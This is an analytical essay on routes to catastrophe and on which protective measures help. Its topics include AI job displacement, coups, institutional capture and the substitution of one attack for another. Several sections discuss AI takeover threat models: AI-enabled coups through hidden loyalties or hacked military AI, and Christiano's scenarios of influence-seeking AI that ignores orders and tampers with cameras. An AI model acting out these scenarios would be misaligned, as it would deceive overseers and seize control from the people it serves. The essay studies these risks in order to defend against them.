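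The two results are compatible because they concern different people. In a hypothetical country with 50 million workers and 900,000 deaths a year, a one-point rise in unemployment means 500,000 people lose their jobs. If 0.4% of them would normally die within a year and the layoffs double that rate, there are 2,000 extra deaths among them. A 0.5% fall in total mortality means 4,500 fewer deaths across the whole country. Both figures can hold if 6,500 fewer people die among everyone else, mostly older people who weren't working but breathe cleaner air.

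For AI displacement, Sullivan and von Wachter's result seems the better guide. Recessions save lives largely because factories and lorries pollute less. AI would remove jobs while production grew, and new data centres would need more electricity, so pollution might not fall.

On that assumption, suppose AI put a billion people out of work and the Pennsylvania effects applied to all of them. With a normal death rate of 0.4% a year, 2 to 4 million more people would die in the first year and perhaps 10 to 15 million over twenty years. The twenty-year total would reach Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths even without any hunger. It would be small compared with the roughly 60 million people who die every year, and it would come nowhere near ending civilisation. The calculation is crude, because American workers often lose their health insurance with their job, and men who lost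 secure careers in a declining industrial region may have suffered more than most people would.

Measured effects on employment have been much smaller than a billion jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. By 2024, AI chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the result is more useful as a starting point than as a forecast.

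### Loan defaults as a way into finance

Displacement might still reach a physical endpoint indirectly, through banks. People who lose their wages may stop paying their mortgages. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) studied American borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. They attributed 70% of the defaults solely to events such as a loss of income, and only 6% solely to the fall in the home's value.

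A bank can absorb some defaults. Suppose it has lent $100 billion, of which $8 billion is its own capital and the rest belongs to depositors and other creditors. If 10% of its loans default and it recovers 60% of their value by selling the homes, it loses $4 billion, or half its capital. If house prices then fall because so many homes are for sale, and it recovers only 40%, it loses $6 billion. If 20% of its loans default, it loses all its capital even at the 60% recovery rate. The bank would probably start lending less well before then, and firms that could not borrow would lay off more people.

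AI could make this worse than an ordinary recession by threatening the incomes of well-paid office workers, whom lenders treat as safe borrowers because their incomes have been reliable. Unlike workers in a normal downturn, they might not find similar jobs when the economy recovered. But companies that profited from automation would be better able to repay their loans, and a growing economy would give governments more to tax. The danger to the banks therefore depends on how fast the losses arrive and whether any of the gains reach the people who owe money.

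Even a severe crisis of this kind may leave the payment computers running, so making them more secure would not prevent it. In 2008 large lenders failed or needed rescuing, but cards and transfers generally kept working because governments and central banks supplied money and guaranteed deposits. Bank capital, deposit insurance and some replacement for the borrowers' lost income protect people in such a crisis.

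Payments through an insolvent bank could still stop if the authorities closed it without arranging for another bank to take over its accounts. Shops and wholesalers that used it would then face the same problem as after a cyberattack. A backup payment service open to any bank's customers would help in both cases, while stronger defences against intruders would help only against a cyberattack.

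## Judging the institutional capture route

People who lost their wages to AI would depend on a government to pay their benefits, guarantee their bank deposits and keep some farmland for food. An AI system or a small group that captured that government could stop all of this without physically damaging anything. Capturing the government would also give them control of the army, the police and the central bank. Political theorists have argued for centuries about whether a state's weapons are what hold it together, and the answer affects how much guarding those weapons would achieve.

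### Whether force or obedience comes first

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. On a simple reading, everything else a state does depends on that force, so anyone who took its weapons would control the state. People answer letters from the tax office, on this view, because they know that bailiffs and police may follow.

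David Hume had argued nearly the opposite in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He reasoned that the governed are always stronger because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion. Hannah Arendt likewise argued in *On Violence* (1970) that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers who are willing to work for him. Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a dictator's money, expertise and police all come from people who obey him, so they can bring him down by refusing together.

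If these three are right, control of weapons depends on control of institutions. A general has ten thousand rifles only while ten thousand soldiers follow his orders, so whoever controls the chain of command also controls the rifles. Locks on the armoury would not stop that person, because the soldiers under their command have the keys.

The two views are closer than they look. Weber's definition includes the word "legitimate", and he wrote at length about why people obey. Hume's argument doesn't mean that a ruler needs everyone to obey. A ruler needs enough obedience in enough units, and can look for others when some refuse. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, China's leaders removed him and found other commanders who would do it.

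### What decides a coup

Coups are a good test because both sides usually come from the same army and have similar weapons. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just over half involved no deaths.

The coup data cannot show whether force was unnecessary, because armed people are present in every case by definition. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes a typical definition from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, under which a coup attempt must involve some part of the military, police or security forces.

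Force can be used, threatened or merely available. Soldiers use force when they shoot. In a bloodless coup, they threaten it without using it, for example by parking tanks outside parliament. Force is available when nobody mentions the soldiers but everyone knows whose orders they would follow.

De Bruin's other findings suggest that expectations matter a great deal. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups against military rulers were less violent than those against civilian dictators, which she attributes partly to military rulers being better at judging whether a coup will succeed. Military rulers also tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to cling to it.

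Singh built a theory of coups on officers' expectations about which side will win. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Orbach (2017) describes two older views that Singh rejected, which treat coups as battles that the more competent side wins or as elections in which officers vote for the side they prefer. Singh had interviewed officers who lived through coups in Ghana, and most told him that they joined the side they expected to win and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

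Suppose a colonel would get 15 years in prison for joining a coup that fails and 5 years for opposing one that succeeds. If p is the chance of success, his expected sentence is 15 × (1 − p) years if he joins and 5 × p years if he opposes. He does better to join only if p is above 75%. With the same tanks, the coup fails if every colonel puts the chance at 70%, because they all stay loyal, and succeeds if they all put it at 80%, because they all join.

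Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Singh said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that they should seize the main television and radio stations, shut down the others and announce that they are in charge. The claim becomes true if the commanders of other units believe it. He added that the strongest plotters have the least bloody coups, and that violence is a sign of weakness. In Turkey's failed 2016 coup, the air force attacked targets in the capital, whereas the country's earlier coups had killed few people or none.

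The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is the clearest case of plotters who had the weapons but couldn't count on their soldiers to obey. According to Singh, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread the message that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

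Orbach doubts that the theory is as general as Singh claims. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, which leaves out some important coups. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Officers who regarded him as divine could not ignore his order, whichever side they had expected to win. In 2016 the Turkish plotters took over a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also notes that several coups have failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster.

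These cases count against Singh's claims that ideology and crowds hardly matter, but they fit Hume's argument well. In Tokyo, the soldiers deserted the rebels because of a belief about authority. For human armies, then, weapons seem necessary to a coup but don't decide its outcome. Protecting weapons from outsiders also wouldn't stop plotters who already command troops.

### Taking power by legal means

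Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that since the Cold War open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common, while *executive aggrandisement*, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his own power one by one, had increased. It is hard to oppose because the leader gets each step approved through parliaments, courts and elections, the same institutions that supporters of democracy want to strengthen.

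In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen cases and identified three causes of backsliding: polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the small size of each step, which divides and disorients the opposition. A government might replace the head of the election commission one year and lower the retirement age for judges the next. Neither is likely to provoke mass protests. In the terms of the disempowerment spiral, the government reduces its opponents' coordination capacity before they agree that there is anything to oppose.

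Institutional capture depends on force being available, even though nobody uses it and often nobody threatens it. If the police could not enforce orders, a dismissed judge could stay in her office and an editor could ignore an order to close his newspaper. The army contributes mainly by not intervening, and it has no legal reason to intervene because the leader won an election and is its lawful commander. The leader gains control of the state's weapons by taking office, so any later misuse of them is authorised.

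Such leaders have usually been unable to make their power permanent. Bermeo judged the newer forms of backsliding easier to reverse than the older ones. Poland's Law and Justice party, for example, filled the constitutional court with its allies and turned public television into its mouthpiece, but it lost power after the 2023 election. This was possible because officials counted the votes honestly and ministers left office when they had lost. A leader who could replace those officials with machines he controlled would have a better chance of staying in power.

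### What automated forces change

Arendt wrote that robot soldiers could overturn her argument, because one person could then command violence without anyone's support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this possibility. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the people behind them needed others to cooperate. If AI systems could fully replace soldiers and officials, then a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to stage a coup without that cooperation.

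Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the citizens' side. A government cannot treat people too badly if its soldiers and police come from among them, since those soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would remove both limits, and automated surveillance could let the state predict a revolt and prevent it.

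Suppose a president needs 20 battalions to carry out an illegal order, and each commander independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model run all 20 battalions and the model has the same 90% chance of obeying, the president's chance is 90%, because the copies will tend to answer alike.

The same arithmetic can also favour the public. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the others from intervening. Suppose one battalion is enough, and each of 20 human commanders independently has a 10% chance of obeying. The chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a single AI model controlled all 20 battalions and had the same chance of obeying, the plotter's chance would be only 10%. The model could also be harder to bluff than a colonel, since it can't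 be imprisoned and doesn't need to guess which side will win. Automation therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on how one model, or a few, would respond to an unlawful order.

Forethought gives reasons to expect the wrong response. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of their armed forces, so they can reasonably argue that machines should obey them. Developers may also struggle to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim the law is on their side. And a government at war, or threatened with one, may deploy systems before anyone has settled the question.

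The report describes four ways to take power with military AI. They differ in whether defences against intruders would help:

| Way of gaining control | Who gives the order | Would keeping intruders out stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machines put one leader's orders above the law | Their lawful commander | No |
| Someone has built a hidden loyalty into the machines | Most likely an executive of the company that made the AI | Only if the protection also covers the company's own executives |
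| Someone hacks the machines | Anyone with much better hacking tools than the defenders, possibly a president | Yes |
| Someone secretly builds a new force | Its owner | No, because the existing army is never touched |

Only the third is an outsider attack, and even then the attacker may hold high office. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president whose legislature opposes him uses hacking tools reserved for a few senior officials to disable some military robots and take over the rest.

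AI could also help human soldiers carry out an ordinary coup. In another scenario, most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would work like Singh's radio broadcast, but without Orbach's problem of rival channels, at least for officers who consult nothing else. Securing the adviser would help here, even though it comes early in the chain and fires no weapon. Hardening a grid could also help. Forethought imagines a leader who attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign state and uses the emergency to take new powers. A grid that withstood the attack would deny him that excuse, though he might find another.

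All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared in April 2025. The methods that use military AI, except the secretly built force, also require a state to have widely deployed autonomous weapons. While human soldiers do most of the fighting, a plotter still has to persuade them. As machines replace soldiers, the plotter depends less on their obedience and more on controlling the armed systems. Someone without office or popular support could then use the weapons to seize the institution that normally controls them.

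### Concentrated power without a coup

Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, has since described how power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she imagined companies and governments using AI systems that do the work of millions of tireless employees to outmanoeuvre everyone else, by striking deals and turning the public against their opponents. She said she was "not centrally imagining this is via building robot armies".

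In her version of the United States, elections continue. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe about issues such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

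Qureshi objected that people would surely refuse to give up political rights that their predecessors had fought for. Hadshar answered that nobody would ask them to. They would keep the vote, but it would stop affecting the decisions that matter. Qureshi also pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell. Hadshar replied that rival powers had conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a single world power would have no rivals. She thought that several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world between them, but was unsure whether this would be technically possible.

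The scenario coherently describes how people lose influence, but it is less clear about what happens when they try to get it back. Suppose a candidate slips through the selection process, wins and orders the largest AI company to break itself up. If the police and army still follow the elected government, the company has to comply or find a way to make the order ineffective. In nearly the same situation in Forethought's report, the company's chief executive responds by building a fleet of small drones and taking over the capital. Hadshar's softer story has no such confrontation because it assumes that no serious challenge arises.

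That assumption is reasonable for one election but harder to defend over a century. If the chance of a serious challenge is 2% a year, the chance of at least one within a hundred years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The oligarchs need some way to survive it, which could be force but doesn't have to be. If the public depends so heavily on the company's systems that breaking it up would stop food deliveries, the new president may back down without any show of force.

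The oligarchs might also control people's money. In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against protesters who had blockaded the capital, and banks froze the accounts of some of those involved. The payment system worked normally throughout. Police also cleared the streets. A court later found the use of emergency powers unreasonable, but a captured government that also controlled the courts would not face that check.

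### The exchange about robot armies

People who worry about AI had already debated the role of force in such scenarios. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways humanity could lose control without one AI system suddenly seizing power.

In the first, which Christiano calls going out "with a whimper", AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes reduces them first by preventing crime and later by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. The same happens to companies, investors and legislatures. Every indicator looks good, but human judgement can't compete with the systems that produce the indicators, and people gradually lose the ability to steer.

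In the second, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as that is the best way to gain more responsibility. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. He adds that the same thing could happen without a visible disaster, and that military leaders might give an order one day "and find it is ignored".

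The objection came from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, who commented below the post that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking the scenarios involved no robot armies. A Vox journalist had just summarised the first scenario as human irrelevance. Shulman argued that by the time of these events, any army worth having would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome even if they united.

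Christiano agreed about the second scenario. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he accepted that his language had understated the destruction. But he thought failure would come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. Shulman replied that other tools might serve the same purpose, but "either way you get to AI controlling the means of coercive force".

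Christiano and Shulman disagreed more about the first scenario. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions whose results look acceptable to people on video. He expected trouble with facts too complicated for people to understand. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of doing so would leave early signs that a weaker AI could catch, though not forever. He also conceded that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time anyone could have done something, and he wrote that it is far too late once robot armies are killing people.

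So the two largely agreed on the order of events, and that order limits what weapons protection can do. Keeping AI systems out of the armed forces would prevent the ending Shulman described. In the first scenario, however, people would still have their weapons but see no reason to use them, because every indicator would look good. Protection would give them more time, which would help only if someone noticed the problem before it ran out.

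Richard Ngo, another commenter, questioned the second scenario, arguing that the AI systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so might police one another. Wei Dai replied that rebels don't need much coordination, and cited the Chinese commanders who became warlords in the early twentieth century as central authority broke down. Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because the post didn't explain whether AI systems would need to control armies, or basic infrastructure, to make the failure irreversible. His complaint is fair, and whether they would need that control depends on which outcome is in question.

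### How much force each outcome requires

Institutional capture can do its harm without a physical step when the harm is a loss of influence and nobody mounts a serious challenge. Hadshar's contented voters and the people in Christiano's first scenario are in this position. Hardening weapons or grids would not directly help them, because no one has attacked anything and these systems are under lawful control.

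Making that loss permanent usually takes a means of coercion held in reserve. This may be an army that never fires, as with the government whose army makes it impossible to remove, or control over the payments and supplies that people live on. Who commands the reserve is then decisive, and people have to settle that before the capture, because afterwards stronger security would help keep the captors in power. Captors could do without a reserve if they managed a population's beliefs so well that no challenge ever formed, but the evidence that AI persuasion fades within months gives little support for this so far.

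A captured state can cause mass death with ordinary force. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming that began in 1958, led to a famine in which tens of millions of people died. Officials took grain that villages needed, partly because harvest reports were inflated. They also beat people suspected of hiding food and stopped the hungry from leaving. None of this required advanced weapons, and better-guarded granaries would have kept food from the starving. A government with obedient local officials, or machines that do their work, could therefore reach a threshold of 10 million deaths.

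A sudden collapse requires less deliberate force than mass killing, but captors who want to rule have a reason to prevent it. Such a collapse better fits Christiano's second scenario, where failures spread and the damage comes from automated systems that stop performing their tasks. Power stations and payment networks that people can run by hand would help in that scenario, whether the failures were accidental or deliberate. Christiano warns that reducing dependence on automated systems could be very expensive.

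Extinction would almost certainly require someone to use force or another means of mass killing. Capturing every government would give the captor control of nuclear arsenals and laboratories, but human soldiers and technicians would have to help kill their own families, and deception would keep them cooperating only up to a point. Vanessa Kosoy, in the same discussion, imagined a takeover by manipulation that ends with everyone agreeing to "voluntary 'euthanasia'", possibly without understanding what it means. Even then, somebody would have to reach the isolated communities that never received the message. Loyal machines would remove the need for human accomplices, so preventing extinction is the strongest reason to keep armed systems under the control of many independent people.

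## Checking how hardening performs against substitution and authorised misuse

Hardening can fail to reduce harm even when a route does end at the protected asset. Substitution may move the harm to another target, or authorised users may do the harm themselves. Both failures are easy to miss. After a substitution, the protected asset's records look excellent because the harm appears in the records of another target. During authorised misuse, the protection may work exactly as designed and also block people trying to stop the harm.

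Aviation provides evidence on both substitution and authorised misuse, because governments have hardened aircraft twice, with metal detectors at airports in the 1970s and reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### What hijackers did after metal detectors

Hijackers around the world seized an average of more than 16 aircraft a quarter before American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Airports in other countries soon did the same, and hijackings fell sharply and stayed down. The detectors would look like a success to anyone who counted only hijackings.

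Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They took quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which several series can influence one another over time. With only two kinds of attack, the equation for hijackings would look like this:

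H(t) = a + b × H(t−1) + c × K(t−1) + d × M(t) + error

H(t) is the number of hijackings in a quarter, and K(t−1) is the number of kidnappings in the quarter before. M(t) is 0 before the detectors were introduced and 1 afterwards, so d measures the immediate change in hijackings that came with them. A matching equation for kidnappings shows whether they changed at the same time. Enders and Sandler explained in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001) that earlier researchers had studied one series at a time. Those earlier studies could detect a fall in hijackings but not a move to other kinds of attack.

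The detectors were associated with about 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds, such as kidnappings, and 7 more assassinations. Together, the two increases were larger than the fall in hijackings, although incidents involving diplomats also became rarer.

The United States got a similar result when it fortified its embassies in 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations rose because attackers waited for staff to leave the building. Enders and Sandler point out that the embassy attacks had usually injured nobody, so the shift to assassinations was a change for the worse.

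These estimates have no control group, so the model attributes any lasting change that began in early 1973 to the detectors unless the earlier counts explain it. That February, the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and a war in the Middle East began in October. It is easy to connect the detectors with the fall in hijackings, but harder to be sure that they caused the rise in assassinations.

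The two economists explain this by the resources that attacks require. Enders, quoted in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, compares terrorist groups with businesses that economise on scarce resources. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, the groups move to similar kinds that now require fewer by comparison.

Suppose a group has a budget of 60. A hijacking costs 6 and is worth 12 to the group, while a kidnapping costs 4 and is worth 6. Hijacking gives more for the money, so the group carries out ten, worth 120 in total. Detectors then double the cost of a hijacking to 12, so the group switches entirely to kidnapping and carries out 15, worth 90. It has carried out half as many attacks again but achieved a quarter less. If the police had instead seized half its money, it could have afforded only five hijackings, worth 60,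 and would have had no reason to switch. For this reason Enders and Sandler favour measures that reduce terrorists' resources over measures that make a single kind of attack harder.

### Whether attackers always switch

Later reviews support partial substitution better than complete substitution, but the evidence is thin. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention methods, summarises a 2006 meta-analysis by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley. Across five studies, tighter airport security reduced hijackings by about 6 per period and increased other attacks by about 6.8. The effect on total attacks was not statistically significant. Attackers may have replaced every prevented hijacking with another kind of attack, or the data may have been too noisy to show a real reduction. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are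 not five independent tests, and none covers the security introduced after 2001. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review of counter-terrorism measures reports almost no high-quality evaluations.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the metal detectors using a different database. They studied only groups that had attacked aviation before 1973, since these had the most reason to look for a replacement. Some alternatives became more common after the detectors arrived, but there was also a *diffusion of benefits*, criminologists' term for a fall in crimes that a new measure was not meant to prevent. For example, a burglar who hears that one street has better locks may also avoid the next street because he does not know where the protection ends. Hsu and Apel add that research on ordinary crime has long found displacement to be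 "far from inevitable".

In 1980, West German police began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. People who stole a motorcycle on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so they became easy to notice. Recorded motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Most would-be thieves apparently did not want a vehicle enough to learn how to steal a different kind.

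Anyone assessing whether hardening will only move the harm should therefore check how hard it would be for attackers to switch methods or targets. A group that has spent years building one skill or one set of contacts loses the benefit of that work if it has to change. AI could weaken this protection by making it easier to switch. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping has to learn how to organise one, but an AI system that can find flaws in one company's software can probably examine another company's software the same afternoon.

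Hardening should also work better when there are fewer alternative methods to switch to. The RAND team found only a handful of methods that might kill everyone, so hardening should be more effective against extinction than against a catastrophe defined by financial losses.

A switch may also leave the attacker with a much less harmful method. A hijacking and a kidnapping each count as one incident, but the hijackers of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people with four aircraft, and no kidnapper could have done that. If detectors had made every hijacker switch to kidnapping, the number of attacks would have stayed the same, but the worst possible attack would have been far less deadly. The worst attack still available is therefore a better measure of catastrophic risk than the number of attacks.

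Substitution can also cross borders, which gives governments a reason to spend too much. Suppose a country gets a benefit worth 5 from protecting its grid, the protection costs it 3, and the attacks it diverts do 3 of damage to its neighbour. If one country acts alone, it gains 2 and its neighbour loses 3. Each country does better by acting, whatever the other does, so both act and each ends up with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, which is worse than if neither had acted. The example assumes that attackers always strike somewhere. If some of them give up, or if both countries invest in restoring power quickly, neither has to gain at the other's expense.

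### The locked door on Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Half an hour after take-off, the captain left the cockpit. Within about thirty seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend towards the ground. About four minutes after the captain left, somebody outside pressed the buzzer to ask for entry. People called on the intercom, knocked, and finally struck the door violently. Air traffic controllers called eleven times. The co-pilot answered nobody, and about ten minutes after the descent began the aircraft hit a mountainside, killing all 144 passengers and six crew.

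Engineers had built the door to resist bullets and forced entry. Cabin crew had an emergency code in case both pilots became unconscious, but a conscious person in the cockpit could override it, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code. The designers had assumed that the threat would come from the cabin, but BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

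The same kind of door helped in 2012, when a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight from New York to Las Vegas. After he left the cockpit, the first officer brought in an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger. The first captain tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him and the aircraft landed safely. The door protects whoever is inside, so whether it helps depends on who that is, and a lock cannot determine that.

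BEA considered several changes, such as a fingerprint reader that would let a pilot in from outside, or moving the door so that the pilots' toilet was on their side of it, but recommended none of them. It considered an attack from the cabin a greater threat than a repetition of the crash, and each change would have weakened security or added cost for little benefit. Very little could be done once the captain was locked out, and BEA's eleven recommendations concerned earlier stages, including medical checks, confidentiality and support for pilots who might lose their licence. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the flight, but nobody had told the airline or the aviation authorities.

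### The return of the two-person rule

Within three days, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines always keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit or reduce the risk in an equivalent way. A flight attendant could sit in the cockpit while a pilot went to the toilet.

The second person can open the door, so she does not have to overpower anyone. BEA also thought another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought, but it warned that the rule could not remove the risk. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground while his co-pilot was beside him, and 44 people died. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain pushed his aircraft's nose down just before landing, and the co-pilot wasn't strong enough to pull it up. The rule also lets more people into the cockpit, and one of them might be dangerous.

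In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice. Flight Safety Foundation reports that airlines could assess the risks themselves and decide whether to keep the rule requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. On 18 May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the rule as the preferred approach. It is still only a recommendation, and an airline can do without it by demonstrating equivalent safety.

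The measure returned mainly for medical reasons. EASA wants to avoid the only pilot in the cockpit falling ill when nobody can get in to help. Its examples include a Lufthansa flight in 2024, when the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was outside the cockpit. EASA also looked at countries where the rule is mandatory, including the United States, China and Japan, and found no new danger large enough to outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. Many people had regarded the measure as a response to one deliberate crash. Deliberate crashes are very rare, so the measure is easier to justify because it also helps with accidents.

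### Which measures stop whom

The table compares the main protective measures by how well they work against outsiders and against authorised users.

| Measure | Against an outsider | Against an authorised user | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and network separation | Mostly effective | Hardly effective | The user already has the password or key |
| Two-person rule | Partly effective | Often effective | Both people believe the same false report, or one overpowers the other |
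| Independent confirmation | Helps against false signals | Helps if the user has been deceived | The user intends the harm, or the sources share an error |
| Delay | Gives time to respond | Gives time to reconsider or object | Nobody uses the time, or the emergency is real |
| Right to refuse unlawful orders | Little effect | Can stop orders from above | The order looks lawful, or a machine carries it out |
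| Stockpiles, manual operation and fast restoration | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | The damage is irreversible, or the stocks are under the attacker's control |

How well a check involving several people or sources works depends largely on whether they are independent. Suppose each of two officers has a 5% chance of accepting a false warning. If they judge it from separate information, the chance that both accept it is 0.25%. If both read the same AI system's summary, the chance may be close to 5%, and the second officer would add almost no protection.

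American nuclear command combines several of these measures. Two officers in a missile launch centre have to act together, and normally so does a second crew elsewhere. The military also tries to confirm any warning of an attack with two different kinds of sensor, satellites and ground radar. These checks work well against a rogue crew or a faulty satellite, but much less well against a president whom an AI adviser has convinced to launch. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the president alone can authorise a nuclear launch and needs no one else's agreement. Launch crews verify that an order is authentic but don't assess whether it is wise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether it is one.

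A US law passed in December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This principle rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but an officer who turns a key on a deceived president's order still satisfies it.

Screening synthetic DNA is closer to access control. Under a 2024 US government framework, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories should compare each order with known dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they should check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. The framework applied through federal research funding, so it did not bind every buyer or seller, and in May 2025 a presidential order called for its revision or replacement. Screening makes it harder for a stranger to obtain dangerous material, but a customer refused by one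 company may look for another that does not screen. It also offers little protection against a respected scientist with an approved project, because her credentials would satisfy the check. A second reviewer at her institution who knows what the project needs would be better placed to object.

In two blackouts, recovery measures let operators begin restoring electricity before they knew exactly what had caused the failure. When hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, staff went to the substations, operated the equipment by hand and restored power within hours. In April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity after a chain of voltage problems, with no evidence of an attack. The operators restarted some power stations without outside electricity and drew power from neighbouring countries. Portugal's transmission grid was working again in about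 twelve hours and Spain's in about sixteen.

By the end of 2026, Britain's system operator must be able to restore 60% of electricity demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. If it could meet this target after a deliberate attack, the blackout would be shorter than the week given in GovAI's description of a catastrophe. The target is harder to meet if attackers have destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Spain could also draw on power from France and Morocco, whereas a failure across a whole continent would leave fewer neighbours able to help. Manual operation works only while a utility still employs people who know how to do it.

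Recovery suits endpoints that do harm by failing. It does nothing about a nuclear explosion and little about a pathogen that has already spread, so endpoints that do harm when somebody uses them have to be constrained beforehand.

### Whether central protection makes an institution worth capturing

Strong protection usually needs somebody in charge. A national agency might hold the access codes for every power company, approve every order of synthetic DNA or have the authority to stop any payment. It could afford better specialists than a small utility could. But anyone who captured the agency would gain all its powers at once, along with the protection of its strong defences.

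The same problem arose after the Germanwings crash, when the head of Germany's air traffic control service suggested developing technology that would let people on the ground take control of an aircraft in an emergency. Such a system might have saved flight 9525 from its co-pilot. But it would also have given anyone who controlled the ground station, lawfully or not, access to every aircraft fitted with it, so one dangerous controller might be able to crash hundreds of aircraft rather than one.

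Suppose a country has 50 utilities of equal size. A central agency that runs them all has a 5% chance of coming under hostile control. Without the agency, each utility is less well protected and has a 10% chance, independently of the others. The average loss is 5% of the grid with the agency and 10% without it. However, the chance of losing at least half the grid is 5% with the agency and less than one in a billion without it. A minister who wants to reduce the average loss should therefore prefer the agency, while one who mainly fears a national catastrophe should prefer separate control.

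The advantage disappears if all 50 utilities use the same control software or follow the same AI adviser, because one flaw or one deception could then reach them all. Separate control also slows some lawful actions. A government that needed to disconnect a dangerous AI system's data centres would have to persuade many companies instead of instructing one.

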